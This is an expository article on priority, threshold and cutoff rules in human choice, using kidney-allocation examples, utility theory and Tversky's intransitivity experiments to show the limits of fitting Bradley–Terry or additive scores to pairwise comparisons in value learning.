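# Priority and threshold rules in human choice, and the difficulty of learning them from pairwise comparisons

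## Choosing between options with several attributes, and what value learning assumes

Many choices are between options that differ in several respects. One flat may cost less, for example, while another is closer to work. Researchers call this multiattribute choice, where an attribute is a feature that describes every option. People may weigh all the attributes against each other and take the option with the best overall balance. They also use simpler rules, such as choosing by the most important attribute, ignoring small differences, or rejecting any option that falls short of some minimum.

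How a person chooses between options matters for value learning, the attempt to infer what a person or group values from their behaviour so that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can act on it. Much of the evidence comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. The standard methods for interpreting these choices assume that they depend on a single numerical score for each option, and many also assume that the score is a weighted sum of the option's attributes.

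### A weighted sum and its exchange rates

Suppose one kidney is available and two patients need it. Three attributes describe each patient: the years of life the transplant would add, the years the patient has waited, and the number of dependents the patient has. Patient A would gain 15 years, has waited 2 and has no dependents. Patient B would gain 10 years, has waited 6 and has 2 dependents.

An additive utility gives each patient a score that is the sum of one separate term per attribute. It is linear when each term is a weight times the attribute's level:

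u = w₁ × (life years gained) + w₂ × (years waited) + w₃ × (dependents)

With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, invented for easy arithmetic, the scores come out as follows.

| Attribute | Weight | Patient A | Points for A | Patient B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 0.4 | 15 | 6.0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Years waited | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Dependents | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | 2 | 0.2 |
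| Score | | | 6.4 | | 5.4 |

Patient A wins by 1.0. The ratios between the weights are exchange rates, so one year of life gained is worth two years of waiting or four dependents. A's five extra years of life add 2.0 points, while B's longer wait and two dependents offset 0.8 and 0.2 of that. Because the rates are fixed, we can also calculate what would reverse the decision. B would tie with A after five more years of waiting, for a total of 11, and would get the kidney with 12.

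An attribute's weight depends on the unit of measurement, and its effect on a choice depends on how far the options differ, so it is easy to misread a weight as a measure of importance in the abstract. The weight on waiting, for example, is a twelfth as large if the wait is measured in months instead of years. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the UK Government Analysis Function, advises analysts to ask people about the swing from an attribute's worst level to its best, and never simply how important the attribute is. Otherwise people will give safety, for instance, a very high weight even where the options barely differ in safety. If waits on a list run from 0 to 20 years while expected gains run only from 10 to 15 years of life, the full swing in waiting is worth 4 points and the full swing in years of life is worth 2, although a year of life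 carries twice the weight of a year of waiting.

Transplant officials in the United States have been building a score of this kind. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, describes a plan, then still in development, to replace an allocation system that sorts candidates into classes with hard boundaries. Each candidate would instead get a composite score based on ten attributes, with initial weights informed by a public exercise in ranking values. The score can be additive without being linear, because each attribute may have its own curve as long as the curves are added up. On the distance scale, for example, a candidate gets full points up to 50 nautical miles from the donor hospital, 85% at 250 miles, 25% at 500 and none at 5,181, so an extra mile matters much more between 250 and 500 miles than it does close to the hospital. Some of those affected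 doubted that every fraction of a point should count. The public comments in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, include a request from one regional meeting to check whether small differences in the score are meaningful and whether categories are still needed.

### What the sum requires of preferences

Some patterns of preference can't be represented by a score. A person might prefer patient A to B, B to a third patient, C, and C to A. A score for these preferences would need u(A) to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), and no three numbers satisfy that. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, makes the same point with a cycle of preferences among tea, coffee and hot chocolate. Such cycles violate transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers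 A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Every utility function, additive or not, requires transitivity. If the list of options is finite, anyone who can compare every pair and does so transitively has ranked the list, and the ranks can serve as scores. When attribute levels vary continuously, a person may compare every pair transitively and still have preferences that no score can represent. The standard example is a strict priority order.

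An additive utility also requires preferential independence, which means that a level both options share on one attribute must not affect which of them is preferred. Suppose two patients differ in life years gained and in years waited but have the same number of dependents. A person might reason that if neither has dependents, it is fairer to choose the one who has waited longer, but that if each has three young children, the kidney should go to the one who will live longer and can raise them. This reasoning is coherent, but no additive utility can represent it, because the term for dependents adds the same amount to both scores and cancels, whether the shared number is zero or three. The Government Analysis Function tells practitioners to watch for people declining to judge one attribute because "it depends" on another, as a sign that the condition may not hold.

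Debreu (2013), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960, proved a converse. The theorem assumes that at least three attributes matter to the chooser, that the chooser can compare any two options and does so transitively, and that a small enough change to an option never reverses a strict preference. If preferential independence then holds for every group of attributes, some additive utility represents the preferences. (With only two attributes, preferential independence is too weak, and Morton explains the stronger condition that replaces it.) A linear utility also requires the exchange rates to be the same at every level, so the fifteenth year of life gained must be worth as much waiting time as the first.

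### From comparisons to a learned score

So far the person behind the score has chosen like a calculator. Real people sometimes give different answers to the same pair on different days, and one would expect this most when the two options seem about equally good. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

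The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. For the two patients the gap is 1.0, so the model predicts that this person gives the kidney to A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3.0 would give about 0.95.

Since only the gap counts, adding a constant to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out. Doubling every weight keeps the exchange rates the same but increases the gap to 2.0 and the probability to 0.88. The overall size of the weights therefore measures how consistently the person chooses, while their ratios determine the trade-offs. Some researchers represent consistency with a separate parameter, β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes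 the choice model most common in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). For two options with certain outcomes, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap multiplied by β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person nearly always takes the option with the higher score.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, describe a program that draws a pair of cases, records which one the person picks, refits its model to all the answers so far, and then draws the next pair. The program can draw pairs at random or use active learning, which selects the pair whose answer is expected to be most informative. The paper reproduces a pair from a kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues. One patient works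 10 hours a week, has 3 elderly dependents and has waited 5 years; the other works 30 hours, has no elderly dependents and has waited 1 year. Both would gain 25 years of life. If the model is an additive utility, the answer helps estimate the weights on work, dependents and waiting time, but not the weight on life years, because the two life-year terms are equal and cancel.

The next step is to fit the weights by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. With a linear utility, only the differences between the options in each pair matter. For patients A and B these are +5 life years, −4 years waited and −2 dependents. Suppose the person chose A. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 gave that choice a probability of 0.73. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the utility gap is 1.0 − 1.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 and the probability of choosing A is only 0.40,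 so this answer favours the first set. One answer cannot determine three weights, so the procedure multiplies the probabilities of all the answers and searches for the weights that make the product largest. In practice, programs minimise the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, which is equivalent. The answer about A and B would add 0.31 to that sum under the first set of weights and 0.91 under the second.

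The learned score can then replace the person's judgment, for example to rank patients the person never saw in an allocation problem. It can also serve as a training target in machine learning, as it does in the standard method for fitting language models to human preferences. As Pukdee and colleagues describe it, developers collect comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, train a reward model whose scores explain those comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses that score well. More recent methods train on the comparisons directly. Nobody has to list the attributes, because the score can come from a neural network that takes the whole text as input. The formula connecting scores to choices is usually still Bradley–Terry.

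The other current use is for moral questions about who should get a scarce good. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, list studies of this kind on kidneys, deliveries to food banks and resources for medical patients. They report that researchers across these applications collect many comparisons, often forced, and then fit a choice model, often Bradley–Terry or a related one. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fit models to individual people's decisions about who should get a kidney. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers asked participants to explain such decisions aloud.

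### Rules that refuse the trade

The procedure rests on several assumptions, which can fail separately. Bradley–Terry assumes that each option has a single score, which implies that preferences are transitive. It also assumes that the gap between two scores alone determines how reliably a person chooses. Two patients who differ slightly on one attribute are then as hard to choose between as two who differ enormously on all three, if the score gaps are equal. The weighted sum adds the assumptions of preferential independence and constant exchange rates between attributes. A neural network reward model can do without the sum, but it still needs the single score if it follows Bradley–Terry. Flanigan and Si question another assumption, that people can always answer decisively. When the choice is forced, a person torn between one patient's long wait and another's long life must pick someone, and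 so must a person who finds two patients interchangeable. In Bradley–Terry, the hesitation of either person can be represented only as noise around a difference in scores.

The most important assumption for what follows is that attributes can be traded off against each other. Under a compensatory rule, a large enough advantage on one attribute can make up for a disadvantage on another. The linear utility for the two patients is compensatory, so B would get the kidney with 12 years of waiting. Under a noncompensatory rule, some disadvantages cannot be made up for, and B might not get the kidney however long the wait. Decision analysts have long distinguished the two kinds of rule. The Government Analysis Function confines its guide to what it calls classic compensatory methods and lists lexicographic methods, which work by priority, as a separate family. It also mentions a hybrid that eliminates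 options below absolute minimum levels before scoring the rest.

Four kinds of rule depart from free trading between attributes:

- Under a priority order, a person compares the patients on life years gained and looks at years waited only if the two are exactly equal.
- With a difference threshold, the person treats a gap in life years below some size, say two years, as a tie and goes on to the next attribute.
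- With a cutoff, the person asks only whether a patient reaches a certain level of an attribute, for instance a gain of at least five years, whatever the other patient offers.
- With a dominant attribute, a single attribute decides the choice at hand and the others have no say in it.

Cousins and colleagues give an example from kidney decisions in which some people cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. They argue that a linear model cannot capture such a rule, and that a neural network might reproduce it without revealing it.

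A person who ranks patients strictly by life years can answer every comparison, and a program that fits a linear utility to a limited set of those answers can still report three weights. If we treat the weights as exchange rates, they imply that some number of years of waiting could make up for a year of life, but no number would be enough for this person. It is therefore unclear what the fitted score means if people choose by such rules.

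## Strict priority orders and the additive utilities that imitate them

A person who ranks patients strictly by life years, and looks further only to break an exact tie, follows a lexicographic order. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only where the first is the same. Take two options with two attributes each, x = (x₁, x₂) and y = (y₁, y₂), where the more important attribute comes first and a higher level is better. Then x ranks above y when

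x₁ > y₁, or x₁ = y₁ and x₂ > y₂.

Under a strict priority order on d attributes, x ranks above y when x has the higher level on the first attribute where the two differ, regardless of their levels on later attributes.

Suppose patients are ranked by life years gained, then years waited, then dependents. Patient A, at (15, 2, 0), beats patient B, at (10, 6, 2), on life years, so B's longer wait and two dependents don't matter. A patient at (15, 2, 1) beats A on dependents, but only because they tie on life years and waiting. A patient who would gain 15 years and one day beats all three, even with no wait and no dependents.

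### The one condition that fails

A strict priority rule meets most of the conditions for an additive utility. Any two different patients differ on at least one attribute, so the rule always ranks one above the other. It is also transitive. Suppose x ranks above y and y above z, and take the first attribute on which the three are not all equal. On that attribute, x is at least as high as y, y is at least as high as z, and at least one of these inequalities is strict. So x is higher than z on that attribute and ranks above it.

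Preferential independence also holds. If two patients have the same number of dependents, that attribute cannot be the first on which they differ, so changing the shared number from zero to three does not change the choice.

The order violates continuity, the remaining assumption in Debreu's theorem on additive utility. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) defines continuity to mean that if xₘ is at least as good as yₘ at every step m, and the two sequences approach x and y, then x must be at least as good as y. Suppose one patient gains 10 + 1/m years of life and has had no wait, while another gains exactly 10 years and has waited 6, and they have equal numbers of dependents. The first patient ranks higher at every step, however small the advantage becomes. In the limit, both gain 10 years, and the second patient ranks higher because of the wait.

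Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) uses a related requirement, the Archimedean condition. If x ranks below y and y below z, then some mixture of x and z must rank below y, and some other mixture above it. Ignoring dependents, suppose x is (10, 2), y is (10, 6) and z is (15, 2). A mixture of 99% x and 1% z has 10.05 years of life and 2 years of waiting, so it ranks above y. So does every other mixture with a nonzero share of z, which means that none ranks below y. The condition fails because no amount of waiting makes up for even the smallest loss of life years.

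Discontinuous preferences can still come from a score. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* credits Debreu with the result that preferences are continuous exactly when they have a continuous utility, which leaves open whether a utility with jumps could represent discontinuous preferences. For example, a person could score patients by adding life years gained to years waited, with 100 extra points for any patient who gains at least five life years. The jump at five years makes these preferences discontinuous.

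### Why no score works on continuous scales

Debreu (1954), in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*, showed that no real-valued utility, even a discontinuous one, represents the lexicographic order when both attributes vary continuously.

Suppose that some utility u represented the order. For any gain in life years t, consider two patients who would both gain t, one after a wait of 1 year and the other after a wait of 2. The second ranks higher, so u(t, 2) is greater than u(t, 1), and the interval between them has positive width. For any larger gain s, the patient at (s, 1) ranks above the patient at (t, 2), because life years come first. The interval for s therefore lies entirely above the interval for t.

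Every interval of positive width contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of two whole numbers. If we choose one from each interval, every possible gain in life years gets its own rational number, because the intervals do not overlap. But we can put all the rational numbers into a single infinite list, and no such list can contain all the real numbers between 10 and 15. There are therefore too few rational numbers to give each gain its own, so u cannot exist.

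The argument uses only two levels of waiting, so it also works when the second attribute is yes/no. Limiting the range of the attributes doesn't help either. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) restricts both to values between 0 and 1, and the order still has no utility function because the first attribute can vary too finely.

*Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) gives the general test behind the proof, which is that a complete and transitive ranking has a utility if and only if it is Debreu separable. This means that we can list options, possibly infinitely many, so that whenever one option ranks below another, something on the list lies between them or ties with one of them. Only patients who gain exactly t rank between (t, 1) and (t, 2), so the list would need a separate entry for every t. Fishburn admits that a condition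 of this sort has no simple intuitive meaning.

Only the tie-break rules out a utility. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) includes the case of someone who cares about only the first of three attributes. That person's preferences have a continuous utility, u = x₁. If a second person also uses the second attribute to break exact ties in the first, no utility can represent their preferences. Yet if life years really did vary continuously, exact ties would almost never occur, and the two people would make the same choice in nearly every case. Debreu's result therefore shows much more about what a utility can represent than about what anyone would observe.

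A list of numbers for each option, compared one at a time in order of priority, can represent a strict priority order. Fishburn calls such lists lexicographic utilities. The Bradley–Terry model can't use these lists directly because it takes the difference between two single scores.

### Finite scales and place value

An additive utility can imitate a strict priority order when each attribute has a finite number of levels. Suppose a survey describes each patient by three yes/no attributes, and we give a weight of 4 to a large gain in life years, 2 to a long wait, and 1 to having dependents.

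| Large gain (4) | Long wait (2) | Dependents (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | No | 0 |

The scores rank the patients in lexicographic order. Every patient with a large gain scores above every patient without one, and within each of these two groups a long wait takes priority over having dependents. Each score is the patient's row read as a binary number, with yes as 1 and no as 0.

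The same construction works for any number of levels. If each of d attributes has k levels, numbered from 0 to k − 1, the weights k^(d−1), ..., k, 1 reproduce the order. With ten levels they are the ordinary place values, and 700 is greater than 699 because one more hundred outweighs nine tens and nine units. In general, one step on an attribute with weight kʲ is worth kʲ points, while the attributes below it can contribute at most

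(k − 1) × (k^(j−1) + ... + k + 1) = kʲ − 1.

The step wins by at least a point.

Any weights will do, not only powers of k, if one step on each attribute is worth more than the largest combined advantage that all the lower attributes can give. For yes/no attributes, this means that each weight must exceed the sum of the weights below it. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, attribute this definition of noncompensatory weights to the psychologists Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage. Martignon and Hoffrage were studying take-the-best, a lexicographic rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some outcome, such as which of two cities is larger. They proved that take-the-best is the optimal rule when the correct answer depends on a weighted sum with noncompensatory weights. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision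 Heuristics*, gives the weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 as an example, and notes that once an attribute has separated two options, later attributes can never reverse the decision.

With three yes/no attributes, the condition matters for only one comparison. Hogarth and Karelaia go through all 28 pairs of the eight possible profiles. In 19 of them, one profile is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, so any positive weights favour it. In eight of the other nine, the weights agree with the priority order as long as the first is larger than the second and the second is larger than the third. The remaining pair compares a patient who has only a large gain with one who has a long wait and dependents. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 favour the patient with the large gain by 4 to 3, as the priority order does. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 favour the other patient by 5 to 4, but agree with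 the priority order on the other 27 pairs.

Weights that fail the condition can also agree with a lexicographic rule on most of the pairs that occur. Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, economics and sport, to predict which of two objects was higher on some outcome. After reducing every attribute to two levels, Şimşek found noncompensatory weights in an average of 17% of the fitted rules, and in less than 1% of them in 32 of the datasets. Even so, in the median dataset, deciding by the highest-weighted attribute on which two objects differed gave the same answer as the full sum for 96% of pairs. These figures describe the structure of the data rather than how people choose.

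Fishburn reaches the finite result by another route, which also explains why it holds. Suppose there are several pairs of patients, with one patient of each pair on the left and one on the right. As a group, the left-hand patients have the same life-year figures, waits and numbers of dependents as the right-hand patients, but in different combinations. Under an additive utility both sides have the same total score, so the left-hand patient cannot be preferred in one pair unless the right-hand patient is preferred in another. Fishburn proves that preferences over a finite set of options have an additive utility if they always meet this condition.

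A priority order always passes this test. If the left side lost no pair, no left-hand patient could have fewer life years than the patient opposite. Life years add up to the same total on both sides, so they must be equal in every pair. The same reasoning then applies to waiting, and after that to dependents, so the left side has won no pair either. Fishburn adds that passing the test does not imply a priority order, since many additive utilities, such as the one with weights of 4, 3 and 2, also pass but do not amount to one.

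### Where the imitation breaks down

Place values also work when the attributes have different numbers of levels. If gains range from 10 to 15 whole years, waits from 0 to 20 whole years, and dependents from 0 to 4, then weights of 105 on life years, 5 on waiting and 1 on dependents reproduce the strict order, because waiting and dependents can together add at most 20 × 5 + 4 = 104. Patient A scores 1,585 and patient B scores 1,082.

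These weights make one year of life worth 21 years of waiting, and they give the right answers only because no patient on this scale has waited longer than 20 years. A patient with no dependents who would gain 14 years of life and has waited 22 would score 1,580. A patient who would gain 15 years and has neither a wait nor dependents would score only 1,575, although the priority order ranks this patient first for the larger gain.

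Finer measurement causes a similar problem. If the survey records life years in months, a month must be worth more than 104 points, so a year needs a weight of more than 1,248. If it records them in days, the yearly weight must be close to 38,000. The required weight is finite at any fixed precision but grows without limit as the measurement gets finer.

Using curved terms does not avoid this problem. Suppose some additive utility represented the order, and let δ be the number of points it gives for a first dependent. Between a gain of 10 years and a gain of 11 we can place as many intermediate gains as we like, and each step must be worth more than δ, because life years come before dependents. With n steps, the whole year is worth more than n × δ, and since n has no limit, no finite number of points is enough. The argument applies even when the scale contains only fractions and the options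 can be put in a list. Fishburn's theorem for such sets guarantees that some utility exists, but it cannot be additive.

An open-ended wait in the middle of the order has the same effect. Each extra year of waiting must be worth more than δ, and one year of life must be worth more than any number of years of waiting, so again its value would have to be infinite. The lowest attribute is an exception, because nothing below it sets a minimum size for its steps. If life years come in whole numbers and waiting is the only other attribute, the utility

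u = x₁ + x₂ / (x₂ + 1)

reproduces the priority order for waits of any length, since the second term never reaches 1. It is additive but not linear, and no linear utility could replace it. Whatever positive weight waiting had, a long enough wait would outweigh a year of life.

An additive utility can reproduce a strict priority order if and only if the top attribute has finitely many levels between any two of its levels, and every attribute between the top and the bottom has finitely many levels in total. This result assumes that every attribute has at least two levels and that all combinations of levels are possible. The common claim that priority rules violate additive utility is therefore correct when the top attribute varies continuously or an attribute in the middle of the order is open-ended. It is false for the finite lists of levels that most surveys use. With such lists, a linear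 utility with steep enough weights produces the same choices as the priority rule, so the two cannot be distinguished from choices alone.

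## Ignoring small differences, and the cycles that can follow

Under a strict priority order, one extra day of life decides who gets the kidney, no matter how long the other patient has waited. Someone who puts life years first may still find this unreasonable, especially because doctors can only estimate how long a transplant would extend a life. That person might treat two estimates as equal unless they differ by at least some minimum amount, called the difference threshold.

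### From ties to cycles

Suppose the threshold is five years and the chooser looks only at life years gained. Then 10 and 13 years tie, and so do 13 and 16, but 16 beats 10. Luce described this structure in 1956 and called it a semiorder. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, gives the usual definition, in which two options tie if and only if their utilities differ by less than a threshold.

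A semiorder on one attribute leaves many pairs tied. A lexicographic semiorder turns to the next attribute to settle them. With two attributes and a threshold t on the first, x beats y when

x₁ − y₁ ≥ t, or |x₁ − y₁| < t and x₂ > y₂.

If t is no larger than the smallest possible difference on the first attribute, the rule is the same as the strict priority order. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer hires the one with the higher score, and otherwise hires the more experienced one.

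Ignoring small differences can lead to a cycle, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose three new patients have the same number of dependents, and a person chooses between any two of them by life years if those differ by 5 or more, and by years waited otherwise.

| Patient | Life years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 13 | 4 |
| C | 16 | 2 |

A and B differ by only 3 life years, which is below the threshold, so A wins on waiting time. B and C also differ by 3, so B beats C on waiting time. But C would gain 6 more years than A, which is above the threshold, so C beats A. If all three need the same kidney, the rule doesn't identify a best patient. A committee that compared two of them and then compared the winner with the third would always give the kidney to the third.

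No utility function fits these choices because they form a cycle. This is true whether the utility is a weighted sum, includes curved or interacting terms, or is computed by a neural network. Steep weights can reproduce a strict priority order when the attributes have finitely many levels, but no weights can reproduce this cycle, even with only three patients. Giving each patient a list of scores in order of priority doesn't help either, because comparing such lists is always transitive.

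The rule does satisfy preferential independence. If two patients would gain the same number of life years, the difference is zero whether that number is 10 or 16, so the number they share doesn't affect the choice.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky wanted to know whether he could reliably get people to choose in cycles, not how common such cycles are. He used five gambles, each with some chance of winning a prize and otherwise paying nothing.

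| Gamble | Probability of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles differ by 1/24 in probability, which is hard to see, so Tversky expected some people to ignore that difference and choose the larger prize. The difference between gambles a and e is obvious, and there he expected the same people to choose the better chance of winning.

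Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who usually chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers.

Since people did not always answer the same way, Tversky counted x as preferred to y if a person chose x more than half the time. He then tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

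if P(x over y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y over z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x over z) ≥ 1/2.

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition, so it cannot reproduce a cycle of majority choices. Six of the eight participants violated the condition, all in the direction Tversky had predicted. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. The violations were significant for five participants by Tversky's statistical test. Afterwards, one participant described the threshold rule almost exactly but doubted that it could lead to cycles.

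The effect depended on how much the gambles differed in probability and prize. Tversky gave another 36 students a single session with three sets of gambles, and 13 met his screening criterion on the original set. Only 6 met it on a set with the differences in probability doubled, and 8 on a set with smaller differences in prize.

His second experiment is closer to the kidney case. Another 36 students chose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 who seemed to use a threshold on intellectual ability, estimated each student's threshold, and used the estimates to design new applicants. In the second session, 30.7% of triples were cyclic. The expected share was 19.9% under the best-fitting probabilities that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and 30.2% under those that fitted a lexicographic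 semiorder. However, Tversky may have encouraged the rule by telling students that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

### Cycles or changing preferences?

A person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate this with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the nearer place, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking changes with the day, but each ranking is transitive.

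This explanation does put a limit on the data. If someone prefers x to y on 90% of occasions and y to z on 90%, both must hold on at least 80% of occasions, and on all of those a transitive person also prefers x to z. In general,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. The adviser satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 violates it, despite satisfying weak stochastic transitivity. When choices are forced and there are at most five options, a set of choice probabilities can come from changing strict rankings if and only if every triangle inequality holds.

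For Tversky's first participant, gambles a, c and e give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is too high, and five other inequalities fail. But Regenwetter and colleagues found that sampling variation could explain failures of this size (p = 0.34). Across the eight participants, they found one clearly significant violation and one borderline case.

The count for weak stochastic transitivity has also changed. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution, and their corrected test left only one significant violator. Using more accurate methods, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues report three in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024). They also cite a 2014 analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, which used Bayes factors to compare each condition with a model that did not restrict the choice probabilities. It found strong evidence against weak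 stochastic transitivity for six of the eight participants, and against the triangle inequalities for three.

| Analysis of Tversky's eight participants | Against weak stochastic transitivity | Against the triangle inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 5 | – |
| Iverson and Falmagne | 1 | – |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | – | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues | 3 | – |

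Regenwetter and colleagues also object that Tversky had picked people who seemed prone to cycles. They repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, again with 20 answers per pair, and added a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. The only significant violations of the triangle inequalities came from one student, in both cash sets. Screening matters for any estimate of how common cycles are, but it doesn't explain why a selected person would keep choosing in a cycle over five weeks.

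Passing the triangle test is weaker evidence of transitivity than it may seem. Suppose a person follows a threshold rule that produces a cycle, but makes a mistake on a fraction e of all choices. The left side of the inequality is then (1 − e) + (1 − e) − e = 2 − 3e, which is greater than 1 only if e is below one third. Someone who makes mistakes more often than that passes the test despite following an intransitive rule. The test also allows any mixture of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles, however odd. Someone who sometimes ranked Tversky's gambles by prize and sometimes by probability would choose the larger prize equally often in every pair. Tversky's first participant did not, so a transitive explanation needs other rankings as well. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

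### Larger samples

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, used many more people and fewer repetitions. They showed each pair of Tversky's gambles twice and used changes of mind to estimate how often people made mistakes. If a person makes a mistake independently with probability e each time, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 32% therefore implies an error rate of 20%. With these error rates, they could estimate how many people had a cyclic preference and how many had only made a mistake.

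Two groups saw the probabilities as numbers. In the first, only 5 of 417 students repeated the predicted cycle on gambles a, c and e. In the second, where the prizes were 100 times as large, 1 of 327 did. A third group saw discs, with or without numbers, and 6 of 321 repeated the cycle. The most common ranking in every group was by probability of winning.

Cycles were more common without the numbers. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 6% of the students and online recruits who saw only discs, taken together, had a cyclic preference, a small share but statistically significantly above zero. They suspect a perceptual illusion that makes two similar discs look the same. People would then weigh the apparent probability against the prize in the ordinary way, which would produce a cycle without a priority rule.

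These studies suggest that cycles are rare even with gambles designed to produce them. They don't settle how often people's choices between patients or job applicants would form cycles. Most of the dispute concerns Tversky's gambles, and Regenwetter and colleagues did not reanalyse his applicant experiment because three answers per pair were too few for their test.

### The priority heuristic

In 2006, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed a rule of this kind as a general account of how people choose between gambles. They called it the priority heuristic. For two gambles with two possible prizes each, none of them a loss, it has three steps:

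1. Compare the lower prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize in either gamble, choose the gamble with the better lower prize.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of winning the higher prize. If they differ by at least 0.1, choose the gamble with the better chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger top prize.

The heuristic rounds its first-step threshold to a convenient number such as 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of $40 or $30, and another offers an even chance of $100 or nothing. The lower prizes differ by $30, which exceeds the $10 threshold, so the heuristic selects the first gamble without going further.

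In Tversky's gambles the lower prize is always zero, so the priority heuristic's first step, which compares the lower prizes, never decides. Gambles one or two places apart in the series differ by less than 0.1 in probability, so the larger prize decides. For gambles three or four places apart, probability decides. The heuristic therefore predicts that most people will choose a over c, c over e, and e over a. In each of the five groups that Birnbaum and Gutierrez tested, it predicted the wrong majority choice for seven of the ten pairs.

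The heuristic's proposers argued that it predicted more majority choices in earlier studies than competing theories did. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that this is weak evidence of how individuals choose. If people have different transitive rankings, their majority choices can form a cycle that matches the heuristic's predictions perfectly, even though no one is following the heuristic.

Other people might have different priorities or thresholds, so Birnbaum looked for predictions that hold for every lexicographic semiorder. One is that when a difference on the first attribute is large enough to decide, nothing on the other attributes can reverse the choice. Suppose someone compares the lower prizes first and regards $20 as a large enough difference. That person must choose a gamble that pays $22 or $20 over one with a 99% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of nothing. Another prediction is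 that two changes, each too small to reverse a choice alone, cannot reverse it together. In the kidney case, a longer wait and more dependents could not jointly outweigh a larger gain in life years if neither could do so alone.

The third prediction is preferential independence, which Birnbaum and Gutierrez had already tested. They offered a choice between a risky gamble that paid $7.25 or $1.25 and a safer one that paid $4.25 or $3.25. Both had the same probability of paying the higher prize. When that probability was 5%, an estimated 95% of people preferred the safer gamble, and when it was 95%, only 7% did. No lexicographic semiorder allows this switch, because the probability is the same in both gambles and so cannot affect the choice. An additive utility over the probability and the two prizes doesn't allow it either.

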